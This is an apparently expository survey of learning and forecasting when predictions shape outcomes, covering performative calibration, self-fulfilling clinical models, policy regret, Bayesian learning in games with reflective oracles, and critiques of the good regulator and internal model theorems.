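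A similar gap can exist when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between 100% and 0%, while the other always announces 50%. Both are calibrated, but their squared errors are 0 and 0.25. They differ in refinement, the part of the squared error left after subtracting miscalibration, which depends on how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The second forecaster misses a pattern that exists regardless of the forecasts, whereas when f(p) = p, announcing 0.5 creates the uncertainty that makes the forecasts uninformative.

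Perdomo's own example shows that the problem remains even when no single forecast matches the probability it produces. The true probability is p + 0.01 for forecasts p up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 for higher ones. A predictor that announces 0.5 half the time and a very slightly higher number otherwise can pass every continuous test to within any chosen margin. Even under an exact test, each number would be off by only about one percentage point. Yet the predictor's squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here, while always announcing 0 or always announcing 1 would give 0.01.

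### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a model can perform well after deployment because its use harmed patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, discuss models that predict patients' outcomes and that doctors use to decide on treatment. They call a model harmful if using it worsens outcomes for some group of patients, and self-fulfilling if it separates patients with good and bad outcomes at least as well after deployment as before.

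Their example concerns radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but may respond better to radiation. Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and everyone used to receive treatment. Six-month survival was 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% for those with slow-growing ones, and a model learned to predict these figures. Doctors now treat only patients whose forecast is above 50%, so those with fast-growing tumours go untreated and their survival drops to 20%.

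A common measure of how well a model separates patients is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The model appears to have improved because one in five patients with fast-growing tumours now dies for lack of treatment.

The example relies on four conditions:

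- Patients differ in one yes/no feature.
- All patients in the original data received the treatment.
- Doctors now treat only those whose forecast of survival exceeds a threshold, which lies between the two groups.
- The treatment helps the group that loses it.

Under these conditions, the AUC always rises, because the group with the lower forecast does even worse while the other group's outcomes stay the same.

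A calibration check would catch the problem at first, since patients with a 40% forecast now survive only 20% of the time. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the forecast for fast-growing tumours falls to 20% and calibration is perfect again. Doctors keep withholding treatment, so the new forecast stays correct. The model is now performatively stable, and nothing in the new data shows that those patients could have done better with treatment.

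Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that stays calibrated after deployment, without retraining, is useless for treatment decisions. If 40% of patients with a 40% survival forecast survived before doctors saw the forecasts, and 40% still do afterwards, using the model has not changed their average survival. A helpful model should therefore lose its calibration. If doctors respond to a high forecast risk of death with effective extra care, fewer patients will die than the model predicted. Miscalibration after deployment can be a sign of success or of harm, and the hospital has to examine patients' outcomes to find out which.

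### What an auditor can infer

Perdomo and Recht value calibration mainly because it gives forecasters and users a shared way to interpret the numbers. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that it matters more than that, because calibrated forecasts also let users work out how well a policy will serve them. If getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, a user should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. With calibrated forecasts, the user can work out the total loss from following that rule without knowing which days will be wet.

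A user who relies on a past record in this way must assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Höltgen proves that if a forecaster's average error over a whole population of cases is 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases will have an average error below 0.05. A good record on 500 cases is therefore strong evidence about the population they came from, provided the sample is unbiased. But when forecasts influence outcomes, gaining readers can change the population of cases. The traffic service's forecast of 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated in a private trial but wrong from the first evening after the public launch.

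A record collected after launch is more useful. If the same people keep reacting in the same way, a calibrated record shows that readers can take the announced numbers at face value, at least to the precision of the test. This helps a depositor decide whether to withdraw money, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster caused the outcomes or whether other forecasts would have led to better ones.

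Suppose two newspapers each cover 1,000 similar banks, and depositors react as in the bank-run example. One newspaper's AI announces a 10% chance of a run at every bank, and about 100 runs follow. The other announces 90%, and about 900 follow. Both AIs are perfectly calibrated, and both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so a test of accuracy doesn't distinguish them either. An auditor who sees only the second newspaper's record could easily conclude that it covers a region with very weak banks. To discover that the forecasts cause most of the runs, the auditor would need to compare those banks with similar ones that received a different forecast or none.

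## Do learning guarantees hold when the learner shapes its own data?

A learning system's history contains only the world's responses to what the system did. Yet two families of theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually do well. No-regret theorems compare its total reward with what simple alternatives would have earned. Bayesian convergence theorems show that its predictions approach the truth.

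### An opponent who copies

In its standard form, regret is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the learner earned. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. The regret after T rounds is the largest value, over all actions a, of

Σ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

The comparison changes the action in round t but keeps the earlier actions fixed, so it leaves out how the opponent would react to the change. Standard algorithms keep this regret below a constant times √T against any opponent, so the regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

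The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how little a learning guarantee can be worth when the learner shapes its own data. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the learner's rewards are as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 104 over 100 rounds. Against the same opponent moves, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the learner has no regret. But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300, almost 2 more per round.

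A learner who always cooperates earns 300 but has a regret of 200, because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. Every cooperative move adds at least 1 to the regret, since defecting earns 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Any no-regret learner must therefore defect in nearly every round, whatever algorithm it uses, and its average reward against tit-for-tat is then about 1.

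Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the standard comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's real moves while the learner secretly makes others. A learner can even reduce its regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad, which amounts to "learning how to make its competitors look bad". They propose policy regret instead, which is the largest value over all actions a of

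Σ [uₜ(a, …, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

The alternative action now replaces the whole history, so the opponent's reactions count. The constant defector has a policy regret of 196 and the constant cooperator has none. If the opponent ignores the learner, the two measures agree.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that standard regret and policy regret can be incompatible, so that doing well on one means doing badly on the other. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a learner must defect almost constantly to have low standard regret. Low policy regret requires an average payoff of about 3, which the learner can earn only by cooperating almost constantly.

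### How long the opponent remembers

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. To prove this, Arora, Dekel and Tewari pick an action that the learner chooses first with some positive probability p. If the learner does choose it first, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it imposes none. The learner then loses about p per round on average, though a different first move would have avoided the loss. Its standard regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss within each round.

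Less artificial opponents cause the same problem. One opponent always cooperates, while another plays grim trigger, cooperating until the learner first defects and then defecting forever. The learner can't distinguish them without defecting. It gives up 2 per round against the first opponent if it never defects, and about 2 per round against the second after its first defection.

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) identifies such traps as the main difficulty. It proves that one policy can achieve the best possible long-run average in every member of a countable class of environments if those environments satisfy a condition called value-stability. Arora, Dekel and Tewari read this as requiring that learners can recover quickly from mistakes.

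Their positive result assumes that the opponent responds only to the learner's last m actions. The learner divides the rounds into batches, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives an ordinary no-regret algorithm the batch's average reward. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent behaves as if the learner had always played that action. Against tit-for-tat, with batches of 100 rounds, the average reward is at least 2.97 in a cooperative batch and at most 1.04 in a defecting one. The algorithm therefore learns to cooperate, although it would have learned to defect if it had updated after every round.

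Batching slows learning. If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows as √T, the batched version's policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. Dekel and others proved in 2014 that no method can improve on this rate if the learner sees only the reward of the action it took.

In many games, the opponent is another learner pursuing its own reward. Arora and colleagues show that if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves hardly changes what it does next. Stability therefore restores the guarantee by nearly eliminating each player's reaction to the other's recent moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners still end up defecting and earning 1 each, whereas two tit-for-tat players would earn 3 each.

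*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) measures regret against alternative strategies that respond to the opponent, as well as against constant actions. By this measure, two players using tit-for-tat have low regret. But the paper proves that low regret is unattainable unless the alternative strategy changes slowly over time and both it and the opponents have imperfect memories.

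Limiting memory to a fixed number of rounds is not enough, because players can store information in their own moves. A grim-trigger player, for example, needs to remember only the last round. It defects if either player defected then, so once it defects, it keeps defecting. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of earlier rounds to fade exponentially. A number γ limits how strongly the opponent may react, and one of their efficient algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8 in two-player games. At that value, an opponent's chance of cooperating can vary by at most about seven percentage points, whatever the learner has done. A second algorithm allows stronger reactions but requires the opponent to change its strategy slowly and always play partly at random.

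### Merging of opinions

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a prior weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict best. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, the learner's probabilities for the whole future almost surely approach the true ones. Two learners who both give weight to the truth therefore end up agreeing, which statisticians call merging of opinions.

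A learner that gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of w assigns every possible history at least w times its true probability. Its total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log(1/w), however long it goes on predicting. For a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, so the learner can't keep predicting much worse than the true hypothesis.

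The proof allows the learner's actions to affect the world, because a hypothesis can describe how the world reacts to them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that the world may change over time and may contain other agents that are also learning. The prior must, however, give some weight to the correct description of the world's reactions.

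Ray Solomonoff's universal induction is an attempt to make the list of hypotheses long enough for any purpose by including every hypothesis that a computer program can express, in a suitable technical sense. Each hypothesis gets a weight of about 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of its shortest program. If the world takes 100 bits to describe, the learner's extra loss is therefore at most about 100 bits. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, combines this kind of prediction with planning.

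Even this list is incomplete. A learner must give zero weight to the rainmaker who defeats every deterministic forecaster. If the weight were positive, the learner's probability for the actual weather would have to approach 1, but the rainmaker keeps it at or below one half. Solomonoff's method can cover all computable worlds only because no computer can carry it out exactly. A world containing a rival that uses the same method is therefore not computable either, and may be missing from the list.

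### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied merging to repeated games. The players in their theorem know their own payoffs, hold beliefs about one another's strategies and choose the best reply to those beliefs. Each player's beliefs must also contain what Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategy the other has actually chosen. If these conditions hold, the players learn to predict the course of play, and it approaches that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

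A carefully chosen list of strategies can easily meet the condition. For example, the list might contain, for each t, a strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best reply is also on the list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if tit-for-tat is added, the best reply may no longer be on the list. A player who suspects tit-for-tat may do best by defecting for a while and then trying to restore cooperation, which no strategy on the original list does.

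Adding the missing reply to the list doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the addition changes the other player's beliefs, which may change that player's best reply, and the new best reply may be missing too. The list has to be a kind of fixed point that already contains the best replies to beliefs about its own members. Finding a large list of this kind is the grain-of-truth problem.

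John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no list can meet four natural conditions at once in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The list includes simple variations of its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomised strategy, the list has a deterministic one whose moves the randomised strategy always makes with at least some fixed probability.
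- Every player has a nearly best reply on the list.

If neither player randomised and each correctly predicted the other's coin, one would match the prediction and the other would do the opposite, which can't both happen. They would have to randomise, but a player who maximises expected reward will do so only if heads and tails are equally good. Foster and Young used this to construct very simple games that add a tiny random amount to each payoff, so exact ties have probability zero. According to *Impossibility of predicting* (2012), players in these games almost never learn to predict one another, even approximately.

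### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case it may answer at random.

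This freedom removes the paradox of a program that queries the oracle about which of its two outputs is more likely and then produces the other. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so each output has probability one half and neither answer is wrong. In the example of the city that sends police when the forecast reaches 0.5, no forecast could be correct, because the response jumped at that threshold. Here the program reacts to a random answer instead of a published number, so the probability of each output varies continuously with the probability that the oracle answers yes.

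An agent can use the same device to choose between two actions. If their values are V₁ and V₂, both between 0 and 1, the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + (V₁ − V₂)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above ½. The answer identifies the better action, and the oracle can randomise if they tie. The best reply to beliefs about programs that use the oracle is therefore another such program, so the list contains its own best replies. Nachbar's result does not apply to the list because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart, which violates the third condition.

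Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this list to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in full, which the 2016 paper did not quite do. They avoid Foster and Young's result because their list is countable and so excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers, though nobody can tell when a guess is good enough.

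All players must use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. It matters a great deal when several sets of mutual beliefs would be consistent, because the shared oracle selects one for everybody. In the bank-run example, this would be like assuming that depositors already agree on which of the three fixed points to expect.

### Right about everything one sees

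Merging makes a learner's predictions accurate for the actions it takes, but not for those it never tries. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium in 1993 to describe the result. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs, which are right about everything that play reveals but may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently.

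Two players defect in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copy each other's last move. Each believes that the other will defect whatever happens. They defect forever, and every round turns out as they predicted. Either player could have started cooperating, which would have lost it 1 point in the first round and earned it 3 points in each round after that if it kept cooperating. A player with 100 rounds ahead would risk this if it thought there was more than about a half-percent chance that the other player was copying. If its initial estimate is lower than that, it never cooperates, so it never sees evidence that would change its estimate.

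Such cases don't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which concerns what the players do. Very different pairs of strategies can produce the same moves. Here the moves match those of two players who always defect, and unconditional defection by both is a Nash equilibrium.

The problem is worse when players don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents in matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads and so loses two thirds of the time. Both can learn to predict the other's coins perfectly, and either could then win every round. But each began with a strong belief that deviating from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither deviates. Both beliefs are false, though both agents also give positive weight to the truth.

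Leike and colleagues' remedy is Thompson sampling. Each agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. The agents then explore enough that the probability of their policies being nearly best replies approaches 1, even if they don't know the game.

However, "best" here means best from the current moment on. An agent that has already defected against a grim-trigger player satisfies the guarantee by defecting forever, because no better option remains. The lost cooperation adds to the agent's policy regret but doesn't violate this theorem's guarantee.

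### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts what it will observe but treats its own policy as outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions, using one set of beliefs about a universe that includes the agents themselves. Such an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself, it expects a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Defection is the standard game-theoretic choice because it gives a higher payoff for each fixed move by the copy.

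The simplicity prior encourages this reasoning because it favours universes in which agents resemble one another, since two similar agents take fewer bits to describe than two unrelated ones. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative to reflective oracles, a prediction method that can consistently predict universes containing agents that use the same method.

The paper proves that such agents, if they have a grain of truth, approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with others' choices. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The agents approach the objective version of the equilibrium, which depends on how similar they really are, only under further conditions.

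An agent can also choose each action by predicting how it will behave afterwards, instead of working out the best future plan. Wyeth and colleagues study one such agent, Self-AIXI. Earlier work assumed that the agent's policy was among the policies it considered possible for itself. Reflective oracles provide a class of policies for which this is true, which the earlier work lacked.

### Trial and error when others know the policy

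Most practical reinforcement learning uses much simpler methods. A value-based learner estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally explores. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges in a policy-dependent environment, it converges to a ratifiable one, in which every action the learner takes is best given that it follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps exploring for long enough and that its estimates become accurate.

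In the two-action game, the second action always looks better by 5, so the learner plays it more and more often, which reduces the rewards of both actions. The learner ends up with 5 per round, but would have earned 10 by always playing the first action. More data won't help, because the learner's estimates are already correct for the policy it follows.

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions respond continuously to the policy, but the learner may not reach it. Bell and colleagues use a problem called Death in Damascus, in which an agent must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which earns 5 on average. Many learners choose the action with the highest estimated value 99% of the time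 and explore the other 1%. Such a learner almost always meets Death in the city it rates higher, so it switches to the other city and meets Death there too. It may visit the two cities equally often in the long run, but it earns only about 0.2 per round.

Learners that shift their probabilities gradually do better. In a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, learners found this policy reliably if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even these learners almost surely never settle on a policy. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, and learners near it tend to move away, as with the repelling fixed points of a bank-run forecast.

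Bell and colleagues' simulations of rock-paper-scissors show something similar. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would produce only draws, the best available result, since any mixture of moves has a negative average payoff. But when the learner plays only rock, paper looks better because it would beat the opponent's rock. The learner moves on to paper, then scissors, then rock again, and in the plotted runs these cycles grow longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that these learners never converge.

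One solution is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In the two-action game, a learner that commits to each action for a long batch of rounds finds that the first earns 10 and the second 5. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also evaluates whole policies. It assumes that the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies, and it compares the learner with the best fixed policy under the response that policy would have produced.

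Aryal and colleagues also evaluate policies directly in small problems where the agent's hypotheses may not include the true environment. Their agent ranks policies by their lowest expected reward over a set of possible environments, so it doesn't need a grain of truth.

This kind of learning takes much longer on larger problems. With ten situations and two actions in each, there are already 1,024 deterministic policies, and a learner that tries each one separately must run every trial long enough for other people to notice the change and react to it.

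## Must a good regulator contain a model of what it regulates?

An agent with a model of how people react could skip most of those trials, because it could work out a policy's effects before adopting it. Many writers believe a theorem guarantees that any successful agent has such a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that anyone who regulates a complex system has to model it, and that the brain therefore must model its environment. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, apply this idea to learning systems. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem proves anything about consciousness, but grants that regulation requires a model and counts a thermostat as containing one.

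Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their title, and their proof assumes that the regulator has no effect on the system it responds to.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns a system's state S, a regulator's action R and an outcome Z. The regulator sees S and then chooses R, possibly at random. S and R together determine Z. The regulator's aim is to make Z as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy,

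H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Suppose a heating controller reads an outdoor thermometer. A third of days are cold, a third mild and a third hot. The heater adds 8 degrees but cuts out at 28 °C, and the cooler removes 8 degrees but runs only when the room is above 20 °C. The table shows the room's temperature.

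| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 12 °C | 12 °C |
| Mild | 28 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Hot | 28 °C | 28 °C | 20 °C |

Suppose a controller heats on cold days, stays off on mild days and tosses a coin to choose between cooling and staying off on hot days. The room is then at 20 °C on five days in six and at 28 °C on one day in six, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the controller always cools on hot days, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

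The proof generalises this example. Suppose that in some state the regulator randomises between two actions with different outcomes. One outcome is at least as probable overall as the other, and always choosing the action that produces it would make the outcome probabilities more uneven, which lowers their entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never randomises in this way. It may still randomise between actions with the same outcome, such as "off" and "cool" on a mild day. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and remove it by picking one of the actions. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one action for each state, so its action is a deterministic function of the system's state, R = h(S).

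### Why a function is not yet a model

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". But the mapping can discard all information about the system. Suppose the owner installs a stronger heater, which adds 16 degrees and still cuts out at 28 °C. Leaving it on all year now keeps the room at 28 °C in any weather. The entropy is zero, so a switch taped to "on" meets both of Conant and Ashby's conditions, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from the switch.

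Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, regardless of whether anyone wants that outcome, so a regulator that keeps a room steadily and uncomfortably hot does well. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead counts a regulator as good if it makes the record of outcomes easier to compress, but the one that overheats the room would do well on that measure too.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem doesn't support the word "every" in the 1970 title, since an optimal regulator can randomise without doing any worse, and its action is then not a function of S. They credit earlier blog posts by the mathematician John Baez and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth also objects that modelling normally means reconstructing something from limited information. Conant and Ashby's regulator sees S directly, so it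 has nothing to reconstruct.

For an AI system, the original theorem therefore supports only a claim about behaviour. If the system sees everything relevant, achieves the lowest possible entropy and never randomises needlessly, it will always respond to the same state in the same way. It might still contain no representation of its surroundings.

### Nothing runs back to the system

In the theorem's causal diagram, arrows run from S to R and from both to Z, but no arrow leads into S. The proof compares regulators while holding the distribution p(S) fixed. Conant and Ashby allow p(S) to drift slowly, in which case the best mapping h drifts with it, but they don't consider drift that the regulator causes.

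If the regulator's policy affects p(S), the theorem can fail. Suppose a night guard can patrol a warehouse clockwise or anticlockwise. Whichever way the guard walks, nothing disappears on a quiet night, and thieves who break in always get away with something, so a random choice of route would count as unnecessary complexity under the theorem. But the thieves watch the building, and they break in on 1% of nights if the route is random and 20% if it is always the same. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.08 bits with random routes and 0.72 bits with a fixed one. The best regulator has to randomise, because the thieves respond to the guard's policy.

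### Does the theorem cover a thermostat?

An ordinary room thermostat has a different causal diagram. It senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome Z, and gets information about the weather only through Z. Its heating changes Z, and Z determines whether it keeps heating.

Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation. They hold that the theorem covers it, because information about the disturbance still reaches the regulator through the system. They also consider it inferior, since a thermostat can't respond until the temperature has changed, so some variation always remains. A cow in an icy wind does better, because its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood cools.

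In the discussion of Alfred Harwood's post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway disputes that the theorem covers any real control system. Regulating something normally means keeping it near a chosen value over time by sensing it. The theorem doesn't involve time, its regulator can't sense the outcome Z, and Z has no effect on S. A thermostat holds the temperature its user has set without modelling or learning anything. Harwood answers that the theorem describes a toy model, which one could imagine repeating at every time step with no memory of earlier outcomes. A regulator that sees S and knows how outcomes arise can also predict Z without sensing it. In a real room, however, earlier outcomes do matter, since the temperature at noon depends on the heating at eleven.

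Some defenders of the theorem therefore unroll the loop into separate nodes for each moment, so that the temperature at one moment affects the heating a minute later. Kennaway objects that a thermostat works in continuous time, and that even in the unrolled diagram the arrow into the controller comes from the previous temperature, not the disturbance. The defenders reply that heat takes minutes to reach the sensor, so a diagram with short enough steps leaves out nothing important.

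Unrolling produces a legitimate causal diagram, but it doesn't justify the conclusion. To apply the theorem to a single step, S has to be what the controller senses at that moment, the current temperature. The theorem then shows that the best heating for the next minute is a function of the thermometer reading, which is already the obvious way to design a thermostat. Over many steps the premise fails, because earlier heating affects the distribution of later readings. The best action for one minute can also be a poor one for the hour. Full power may bring the room to 20 °C quickly but leave the radiators so hot that the temperature overshoots.

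### Storing information for an unknown task

Wentworth keeps the one-way diagram but aims for a more meaningful conclusion. In his first version, the regulator sees only some evidence X about S, such as a barometer reading, and maximises expected utility instead of predictability. If two readings imply the same probabilities for cold, mild and hot weather, the regulator faces the same decision, and responding differently would add needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator's action therefore depends only on the probabilities of S given X, as if it had calculated them and then discarded the reading.

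Harwood proves the same result for a regulator that minimises entropy, and he allows the outcome to be partly random. The proof is harder because the best response to one reading now depends on the responses to the others. Suppose two readings are equally common, and the room is always at 20 °C after one and at 12 °C after the other. The temperature is certain given either reading, but its overall entropy is 1 bit. Harwood solves this by using the fact that a mixture of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the average of their entropies. So if two actions lead to different overall distributions, randomising between them is always worse than choosing the better one.

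Harwood stresses that these results concern a regulator's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. A printed list that gives an action for each reading could satisfy them.

Wentworth's stronger theorem does concern what the regulator stores. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M and can't look at X again. It then receives a further input Y, which determines its task. The theorem has two main conditions:

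- For any two different sets of probabilities for S that the evidence could imply, at least one possible task requires different actions.
- M contains no more information than the best performance requires.

M must then correspond one to one with the probabilities of S given X.

Suppose a building's control system reads weather data in the morning and decides in the evening whether to drain the pipes. Draining is worthwhile if the chance of frost is higher than the cost of draining divided by the cost of a burst pipe. If that ratio is always 0.5, the system needs to store only whether the chance of frost is above 0.5. If the ratio could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the system has to store which of four ranges the chance falls in. If the ratio could be any number between 0 and 1, the system has to store the exact chance of frost.

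Here the theorem does establish an internal model, in the sense of a stored summary of what the evidence implies about the world. It gives some reason to expect that an AI system with limited memory and many different tasks to perform will store such information. But actual systems are not perfectly optimal or economical. The stored probabilities also needn't include any account of what causes frost.

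The theorem also assumes that the system's actions don't change S. A traffic service could meet this condition if S described how drivers are disposed to react, as in the repair of Savage's theory. If its tasks were varied enough, the service would then have to store probabilities for those dispositions. But if those dispositions change in response to the service's policy, no fixed set of probabilities describes them, and the proof no longer applies.

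### The internal model principle

Control theory has a related result that does allow feedback. The internal model principle, which goes back to work by Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham in the 1970s, describes a system made up of a controller, a plant (the thing under control, such as a room) and an environment (the source of disturbances, such as the weather). The controller and the plant can affect each other.

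Suppose a room would be 8 degrees too cold without heating. Every hour, the controller measures how far the room is below 20 °C and raises the heating by that amount. The heating starts at zero, so the controller finds a gap of 8 degrees and raises the heating by 8. The gap is now zero, so the controller makes no further changes, and the heating level matches the original 8-degree shortfall.

Now suppose the weather gets colder, so the shortfall grows by one degree every hour. The controller's heating always matches the previous hour's shortfall, so the room stays at 19 °C. To keep it at 20 °C, the controller would have to raise the heating by one degree an hour even when there is no error. Its workings would then have to reproduce the pattern of the weather, and this reproduction is the internal model.

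Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a general version of the principle:

- The environment affects the plant, but neither the plant nor the controller affects the environment.
- The whole system eventually reaches a set of target states and stays there.
- Once the system is on target, the controller runs by itself, without responding to the plant.
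- On target, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under these assumptions, each state of the environment has a corresponding controller state, and the two change in step. Letting the environment run for an hour and then looking up the matching controller state gives the same answer as looking up the controller state first and then letting the controller run for an hour. Several environment states may share a controller state, so the model can be simpler than the environment.

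*The Internal Model Principle*, also by Harwood, explains the third assumption by noting that such a controller receives only an error signal, which is zero when the system is on target. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many controllers violate this assumption because they have to keep responding to noise to stay within a margin. For example, a thermostat switches on and off to keep a room between 19 °C and 21 °C. Baltieri and colleagues also find the fourth assumption hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the environment alone.

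The no-influence assumption now applies to the disturbance instead of the plant. This is reasonable for weather, but not for competitors or drivers who respond to the controller. A modeller can treat whatever responds as part of the plant, but then less remains in the environment for the controller to model. If nothing outside the plant varies, the environment has only one state, and by the fourth assumption the whole system must settle into a single state. For example, a traffic service could announce 0.5 every morning to drivers whose reactions never change. Its forecast would be correct, and the principle would require the service to contain nothing more than that constant number.

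### Do matching states make a model?

Even when all the assumptions hold, the match between controller and environment may be a coincidence. In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood imagines one clock in Aberystwyth and another in Brighton. Their states match perfectly, so each counts as a model of the other, but moving the hands of one doesn't change the other.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives a stranger example. High and low waves alternate on a beach, one each hour. The first wave either throws a slightly radioactive rock far up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and the rock stays where it lands. Its radioactivity acts as a clock, and its position records the height of the first wave. The height of every later wave can be worked out from these two facts, so the rock's states, grouped appropriately, satisfy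 the principle's definition of a model. Yet the rock doesn't regulate anything or use this information.

Thobani argues that a genuine model must make predictions an agent can use to guide its behaviour. This seems right for alignment researchers, who want to know what a system will do in new circumstances. The internal model principle can justify looking inside a successful controller for something that tracks an outside disturbance. But as Harwood notes, the principle covers only states where the system is already on target, so it provides no evidence that the controller can predict what happens elsewhere.

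### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a version in which the agent and environment influence each other at every step. The agent acts, the environment changes in response and returns a sensor reading, and the agent updates its internal state. An observer chooses a set of good states for the agent and environment together. The agent counts as a good regulator if some non-empty part of that set is closed, meaning that the pair never leaves it after entering.

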